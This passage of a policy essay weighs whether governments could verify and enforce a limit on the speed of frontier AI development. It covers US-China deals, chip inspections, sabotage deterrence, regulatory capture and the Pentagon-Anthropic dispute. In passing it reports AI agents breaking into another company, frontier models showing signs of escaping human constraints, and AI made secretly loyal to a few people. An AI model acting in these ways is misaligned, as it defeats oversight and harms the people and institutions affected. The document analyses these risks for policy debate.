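The middle range exists only if the stakes are high and the everyday benefits of AI are moderate. If those benefits are small, any large enough gap works, since the side that is behind may drop out even without a deal when it has little hope of winning. If they are very large, no gap works, because both sides want to do the research for those benefits alone.

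Nobody knows how many "discoveries" separate the United States and China, but both conditions look doubtful given a gap of a few months and huge commercial profits from AI. The deal also requires China to let the United States reach transformative AI first. A government that fears American domination would want a promise about what happened afterwards, but by then it could not enforce that promise by threatening to resume racing. The deal is more promising for countries further behind, which might give up frontier development in return for cheap access to good models.

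### What inspectors could detect

Any limit that covers both countries needs verification. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models could monitor each other by giving evaluators access. Two rival governments would be much less willing to grant that access.

Satellites can find large data centres, because the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines are hard to hide. The electricity supply gives a rough idea of how many chips a site could run, and visiting inspectors could count them. None of this reveals whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to tell apart from outside, because a model trained this way spends much of its training producing answers, as a model serving customers does.

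In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what AI chips were being used for. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors would pick chips at random, repeat small parts of the recorded training and see whether the results matched the snapshots. If an illegal run used 5% of a country's registered chips, a random check of 100 chips would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one from that run. If it used 1%, the chance would be 63%, and inspectors would need to check about 460 chips to raise it to 99%.

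This works only for chips the inspectors know about. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were Nvidia H100s working together at 40% of their top speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in about three weeks. A run ten times as large would take seven months. The chips would also draw around 200 megawatts, which is hard to conceal at one site but easier if the chips are spread over several.

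As of 2026, governments could probably detect a very large undeclared data centre being built, but could not rule out a smaller secret project. They have no way to detect a better algorithm from outside. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that there are no common standards for verifying AI development and no independent body to apply them. It adds that developers may produce several generations of models while diplomats negotiate, and that the US military has arranged with eight technology companies to use their AI on classified networks, which foreign inspectors would be unlikely to get access to.

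Fudan University argues that thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups make it impossible to cover everyone. That is true of AI research in general but much less true of the frontier, where training takes so much hardware that only a few organisations can afford it. A treaty could work despite some small-scale cheating if cheaters needed a long time to gain a decisive advantage.

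### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect states to restrain each other without a treaty. Transformer recounts that the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Six weeks later, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They argued that no country could safely rush to build superintelligence, because its rivals would sabotage the attempt.

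A state that saw a rival approaching dominance could begin with covert interference and cyberattacks. If those failed, it could attack the data centres themselves. If each side expects this, neither gains by rushing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the world.

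Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research organisation RAND are among the critics who question the comparison. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but progress in AI is gradual and much of it is secret, so a state might strike too late or over a false alarm. The target could lose little time by spreading out its computers, protecting them better or keeping copies of its models elsewhere. It might also retaliate, and a war between nuclear powers could kill more of the people the threat was meant to protect than a slightly faster race would.

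Someone who believes that superintelligence would let America dominate China should expect China to believe it too, and to act on it. An American dash for the lead would then risk war, and that risk has to be weighed against the risk of falling behind. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a shift in power could make states quick to strike in a crisis, even if the fear was unjustified.

Better verification would also help here, because a state that can see what its rival is doing has less reason to attack on suspicion alone. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the two countries, combines inspections with the threat of sabotage.

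### The view from China

The rival-country objection assumes that China would keep racing while America waited. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin calls this "one of the biggest misunderstandings" about AI in the two countries. Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, and that American warnings about a race, and talk of winning it, could provoke one. In 2024, for example, a commission set up by Congress called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence.

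In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

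China still sets no limit on the speed of AI development, and an essay in a party journal is not policy. But the journal, Qiushi, answers to the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, so the essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders are unaware of the danger or think it is an American fantasy.

Chinese scholars have been much more suspicious of American companies that ask everyone to slow down. Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University analysed a report that Anthropic published on 4 June 2026, which said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public three days before the report, and it released two more powerful models five days after it. Yao and colleagues suggest that the company's warnings also advertised how advanced its technology was, and that a pause would have protected its position.

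Yao and colleagues also make a geopolitical argument. Anthropic's two well-known restrictions on military use forbid mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which leaves foreigners exposed to many other military uses. The company had also reportedly sent engineers to help the US National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations. To Beijing, a pause proposed by a company that helps American spies looks like an attempt to stop China from catching up. In *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, Zhou (2026) similarly interprets the American debate as a struggle over who gets to define safety and write the rules.

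These motives don't show whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a true warning. But they matter for diplomacy, because China is unlikely to accept a limit that American companies have designed around their own lead. The Fudan scholars also doubt that companies can solve the problem without enforcement by states, a view close to that of advocates of government limits. Unlike those advocates, they expect that no major state will restrain itself.

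The two governments have reached one small agreement. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to give up anything it wanted, and neither can check that the other is keeping its word. A shared limit on the speed of AI development would require each government to give up far more and to let the other's inspectors see how its most valuable computers are used.

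## Can governments be trusted with this power?

A government that can slow every AI developer can also do a great deal of harm. Officials may know too little to set a sensible limit, or they may set one that suits the largest companies. They may want powerful AI for their own armies and police. They may use the limit against people they dislike, or refuse to give up the power. Premise 6 holds only if all this would do less damage than the race.

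### What regulators don't know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central office can run an economy well, because the knowledge it would need is scattered among millions of people. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it without needing to know why. An AI regulator has a similar problem. Developers know what their unreleased models can do, which precautions are useless and what a month's delay would cost, and they have reasons to give officials a slanted account.

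But prices don't supply the knowledge that governments lack about AI's dangers. Nothing becomes more expensive when a training run adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, so prices can't lead people to reduce that danger the way they lead people to use less tin when it is scarce. Hayek himself accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that the price system can't deal with the smoke and noise of factories, and that society needs some substitute for it there.

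His objection applies most strongly to detailed rules. An official who prescribes safety tests must know almost as much as the developers. Much less knowledge is needed to set a waiting period before any developer can use a new model to build the next, but the official can still choose the wrong length. If the wait is 90 days when 30 would have been enough, the earlier break-even calculation implies that the two extra months do as much harm as raising the risk of extinction by 0.13 percentage points if AI would prevent every death, or by 0.013 points if it would prevent a tenth of them.

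The economist Kenneth Rogoff, in *Kenneth Rogoff warns that the quest for AI dominance is driving governments* (2026), accepts that regulators will make mistakes and that some rules will be too strict, but he argues that people can correct those errors, whereas the consequences of rushing may be permanent. Although rules can be corrected, some of the harm they cause is also permanent, as when a patient dies waiting for a treatment. Still, humanity cannot recover from extinction, which is a reason to prefer a limit that is somewhat too strict to one that is somewhat too loose.

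David Collingridge described a different problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can control it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, people depend on the technology and control is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

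Several AI rules have already missed in this way:

- The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by their use, such as hiring or policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators had to add them.
- New York City made employers audit their hiring algorithms for bias from 2023. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does.
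- Legislators in Utah and Washington proposed making companion chatbots remind people, sometimes every hour, that they are using AI. The law scholar Kevin Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, objects that nobody knows whether this works, and that constant reminders may teach people to ignore more important ones.

A speed limit could miss too, as a limit on loss would have stopped one OpenAI model and allowed a more capable one.

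Amodei raises both Hayek's and Collingridge's objections in his June essay, and his move from disclosure rules to binding tests shows how briefly a rule may stay useful. He already feared that the steps governments were starting to take were at least a year out of date.

A speed limit can lengthen that period. Suppose AI takes one year to go from the first clear warnings to a point where control is very hard, and a legislature needs two years to pass a good law. The law would come a year too late, but if development ran at half speed, it would come just in time. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse, and a legislature can repeal a speed limit much more easily than anyone can recall a published model.

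Ignorance also does harm when each side thinks the other is handling the problem. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, on the companion website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that policymakers in Washington often assumed the companies had AI under control, while people in the industry expected regulation to solve the problem. Officials have less excuse for that assumption now that more than a thousand people in the industry have signed a request for help.

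### Rules that serve the companies

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Suppose a rule would earn three companies an extra $1 billion each and cost 300 million customers $20 each. The customers would lose $6 billion, twice what the companies would gain. But each company would spend millions on lobbying for the rule, and hardly any customer would write a letter to save $20.

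Stigler listed what an industry might want from the state: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitutes, and fixed prices. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new major carrier since it began licensing American airlines in 1938.

Companies do better still with sincere allies. Bruce Yandle, another economist, pointed out in 1983 that a ban on Sunday alcohol sales benefits both Baptists, who argue for it publicly on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who quietly sell more while the legal shops are closed. Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in his 2023 essay, with people who fear AI as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers.

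David Sacks has made the charge most often. In October 2025, as the White House's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In August 2026 he said a federal AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait for approval while China raced ahead (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

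The investor Ben Horowitz focuses more on openly published models. In the podcast episode *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), he argues that these models are critical for security, innovation and competition, and discusses what would happen if a few frontier developers dominated the industry. Both men are venture capitalists, so they too have money at stake in how governments regulate AI.

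The writer Cory Doctorow argues from the opposite side, calling worry about intelligent AI "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy" in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (April 2026). He also thinks corporations have already taken over legislatures, agencies and courts, which would make any AI regulator suspect from the start. He wrote this before the developers' joint statement in July, and he was criticizing the fear of AI, not requests for a slower pace. But in June he told an interviewer that he saw no need for a moratorium (Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*, 2026).

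*Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a reply on a forum for effective altruists, accepts much of Doctorow's case against the industry but calls it a fallacy to conclude that catastrophic risk is only marketing. The events of July support the reply, since OpenAI's agents did not need to be intelligent in Doctorow's sense to break into another company.

### How a rule could shut competitors out

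Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If testing and reports cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.04% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million spends 20%. Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, mainly by exempting developers below a threshold of revenue or spending. Frazier notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them. An exemption also does little for a company that wants to reach the frontier, because the company will lose it as it grows.

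Open models are more vulnerable to regulation because once anyone can download a model, its developer can't withdraw it or monitor what people do with it. A rule requiring developers to be able to do either would in effect forbid publication, and so remove a cheap substitute for the large companies' products. It would also close off a possible way to slow the race, because in Gan's model developers who share every advance immediately have no lead to protect. But nobody can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models while dealing with their particular risks.

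A company may also want a rule for a reason unrelated to keeping competitors out. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms in a crowded race can expect a loss from racing and still be unable to stop, so a limit that bound all of them would make them better off. The two motives should lead companies to ask for different rules.

| | A company that wants protection from competitors | A company that wants to escape the race |
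|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Everyone, including start-ups | The most advanced developers, itself included |
| Limit on its own speed | None, only paperwork it can afford | Yes, if its rivals have the same limit |
| Open models | A general ban | Rules for the most dangerous ones |
| Inspectors | Friendly ones | Ones its rivals will believe |

Anthropic's public proposals fit the last column better. But a speed limit that delays all frontier developers equally preserves their order, and Anthropic was in the lead when it asked for one. It may well be acting from both public interest and self-interest. Yandle's bootleggers profited from the Sunday ban, but their profit had no bearing on whether drinking was harmful.

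Kahn thinks Sacks exaggerates the threat to competition. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they must follow rules on food, labour and liability. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is not very reassuring about AI, because the cost of computing power already keeps the number of frontier developers small.

Capture can also make a regulator too lenient. The Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's model for AI regulation, let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. One of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total, after faulty sensor readings triggered software whose dangers Boeing had played down. For people outside the AI race, this kind of capture is much worse than an entry barrier that makes AI more expensive, because a lenient inspector may let a catastrophe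 happen.

American aviation also suggests how to limit the damage. Starting in 1978, Congress took away the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes and fares, and new airlines entered the market, but the safety rules stayed. An AI regulator likewise needs no power over prices or the number of competitors. The risk of capture is a good reason to deny it those powers and to stop developers from choosing their own inspectors. It is a weaker reason to reject limits altogether, because without them the companies decide for themselves how fast to go.

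### A government with its own reasons to race

Governments want AI for war, espionage and policing, and some see a slower pace as a threat. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Trump administration responded to developers who wanted to slow down by saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Rogoff says the United States and China are in an arms race that neither is willing to slow. According to the full headline of his article, governments are adopting AI faster than they can manage it. He fears that social instability caused by AI will give governments an excuse to expand their authority. He sees signs of this under Trump, but thinks a future Democratic administration might be just as willing to exploit AI.

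Governments may use AI even when it performs poorly. In his interview with Salon, Doctorow argues that AI suits mass surveillance because frightening people into obedience doesn't require accuracy. He also thinks its most dangerous use in war so far has been as an "accountability sink", which lets commanders blame a machine for the people they kill.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government punished an AI company for refusing to lift two restrictions on the military use of its models. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began.

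American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms allowed them to use it for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see directly what the military did with Claude.

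In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Lin noted that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied that national security depended on the company.

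Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic told the courts it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

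Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, writing that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press.

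On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a security risk. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, the two judges later in the majority stressed how unpredictable AI is, and one called it "a fundamental black box". That description fits every developer's models, but the Pentagon singled out the company that had refused its terms.

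On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The appeals ruling remains in force in the meantime.

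Joel Thayer (2026) makes a reasonable argument for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He writes that a military can't plan with confidence if a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That justifies buying from someone else, which Lin agreed the department was free to do and Amodei had offered to help with, but not cutting the company off from customers who have nothing to do with the military.

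Anthropic's restraint concerned military use of AI rather than the pace of development, so the dispute isn't direct evidence about a speed limit. But it shows that a government may punish a developer it considers too cautious. Less than four months later, the same government took Anthropic's newest models off the market because it thought they were too dangerous. A company can hardly plan for safety if one department may penalise it for holding back and another for going ahead.

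### Binding the government too

Defenders of government limits can reply that the Pentagon would want the same AI systems even if no regulator existed. The main danger is that the government would exempt its own projects, because the limits would then hold back every other developer while the government continued. Companies might also move their most advanced work into the exempt programme.

Nuclear history gives some grounds for this worry. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. The new regulator had no authority over most of the government's weapons plants, which continued to supervise themselves. The government expects the clean-up of one of them, Hanford in Washington State, to cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

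A law could instead apply the same speed limit to military projects and give inspectors with security clearances access to them. Kahn mentions an exemption for national security models as a possible compromise but thinks it would probably be a bad idea. He points out that the United States won the Cold War with fairly strict rules on nuclear material. But a president who wants to beat China may refuse to sign a law without an exemption, so this objection is hard to answer by better drafting alone. It is strongest when officials think they are losing the race.

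### Too much power in one place

Even a well-informed and honest regulator might leave too much power to its successors. Officials can use the power to refuse licences to demand favours from applicants. A national project would concentrate power further by putting the most capable AI under a single chain of command, with no domestic rival to match it.

Amodei explains that this could be worse than earlier concentrations of power because a government that wants to break the law has always needed soldiers and civil servants to carry out its orders. Some of them refuse, but an army of automated drones might not. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) adds that a few people could make AI systems loyal to themselves, perhaps secretly, or keep the most powerful ones from everyone else. Amodei concludes that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or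 companies.

People in other countries would have even less protection, since they can't vote the American government out. After Washington cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 in June, the British government began to assess the harm that losing access to American models would do, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Kahn.

Sacks objects to Amodei's proposals on the grounds that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". That is a strong argument against a national project but a weak one against a speed limit, which can leave many developers in place, as the AI Futures Project's Plan A would. The power officials gain depends mostly on how much discretion they have, so a licence they can refuse at will gives them far more power than a fixed waiting period for everyone.

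### What safeguards can and can't prevent

A **narrow mandate** is the most obvious protection. Amodei's June proposal would let the government block a model only for four dangers, one of which is loss of control. But officials and judges can stretch narrow words. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies, which had supported Anthropic in court. "Loss of control" would be at least as easy to stretch as "supply chain risk".

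**Courts** can overrule an official who abuses the law, but they are slow, and they defer to the government in wartime. Lin ruled six months after the ban began. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, because it did not want to manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the later ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

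Requiring the government to win in court before it acts would protect companies better, but it could leave a dangerous system running for months. A compromise would be an emergency order that lapses after two weeks unless a judge extends it. Federal courts already use orders like this when there is no time to hear both sides. Such an order would limit the harm from one bad decision, though an official could still use it to ruin a product launch.

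With several evaluators, no single one can approve a dangerous model or reject a safe one on its own. Suppose each evaluator misses a certain danger 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7%. If they all run the same tests on the same data from the developer, the chance may be close to 30%. Evaluators also can't stop a government from ignoring them, and none could stop the Pentagon from calling Claude a security risk.

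**Expiry dates** make legislators look again at a law they passed in a hurry. Frazier wants them in AI laws, along with money to gather data on whether the rules work. Doctorow compares the fear of superintelligence to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. He asks how anyone who accepts such a bet would know they had lost. If a tiny chance of catastrophe can justify a limit, no evidence will ever be enough to lift it. Expiry dates would partly answer this objection, because legislators would have to reconsider the limit anyway.

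But renewal can become a habit. American law ends a national emergency after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have kept renewing it for more than 45 years. An expiry date can also cause the opposite problem, a sudden rush on the last day, because developers know exactly when to have their chips ready. A law that relaxed the limit in stages would avoid that rush.

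Some protections limit the state's own use of AI rather than its control over developers. Amodei suggests banning fully autonomous weapons inside the country, giving courts an off switch for them, and ensuring that anyone facing government action has AI as capable as the government's. These measures would make a seizure of power harder with or without a speed limit. But they depend on officials obeying the law when they have the most to gain by breaking it.

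### A flawed state or an unregulated race

No country has an ideal regulator, so the useful comparison is between an unregulated race and a limit run by officials who often make mistakes.

Suppose the race carries a 5% risk of extinction, and a limit that delays AI by a year would cut this to 3% if officials ran it well. If they ran it badly, it would cause the same delay but leave the risk at 5%. Suppose also that a permanent dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction. The next table shows how much the limit could add to the chance of such a dictatorship and still be worthwhile, using the harm from delay in the earlier break-even calculation.

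| Chance that officials run the limit well | If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | If AI would prevent all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.8 points | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 1.8 points | 0.5 points |
| 25% | 0.8 points | Not worthwhile |

Officials who fail half the time can therefore still be better than none, as long as their failures only waste time. The case for a limit is much weaker if they fail more often, if the delay does great harm, or if the limit makes tyranny noticeably more likely. It is weaker still for someone who assumes a starting risk of 0.5% instead of 5%.

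The chance of dictatorship in the table includes only the risk that the limit adds. An unregulated race might also lead to dictatorship, if one company gets far ahead or a government takes over the winner. Hegseth threatened to commandeer Claude, and the Commerce Department switched off Anthropic's models, without any law limiting the pace of AI. Rejecting such a law would leave officials with those powers, and with the vague statutes and private letters through which they have used them.

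The design of the limit matters more than whether it comes from a government. Officials have few chances to reward friends or punish critics if every developer, including the government's own projects, has to wait the same number of days. But letting one official grant or refuse each licence, or letting a single national project hold the best AI, could plausibly add a percentage point or two of risk.
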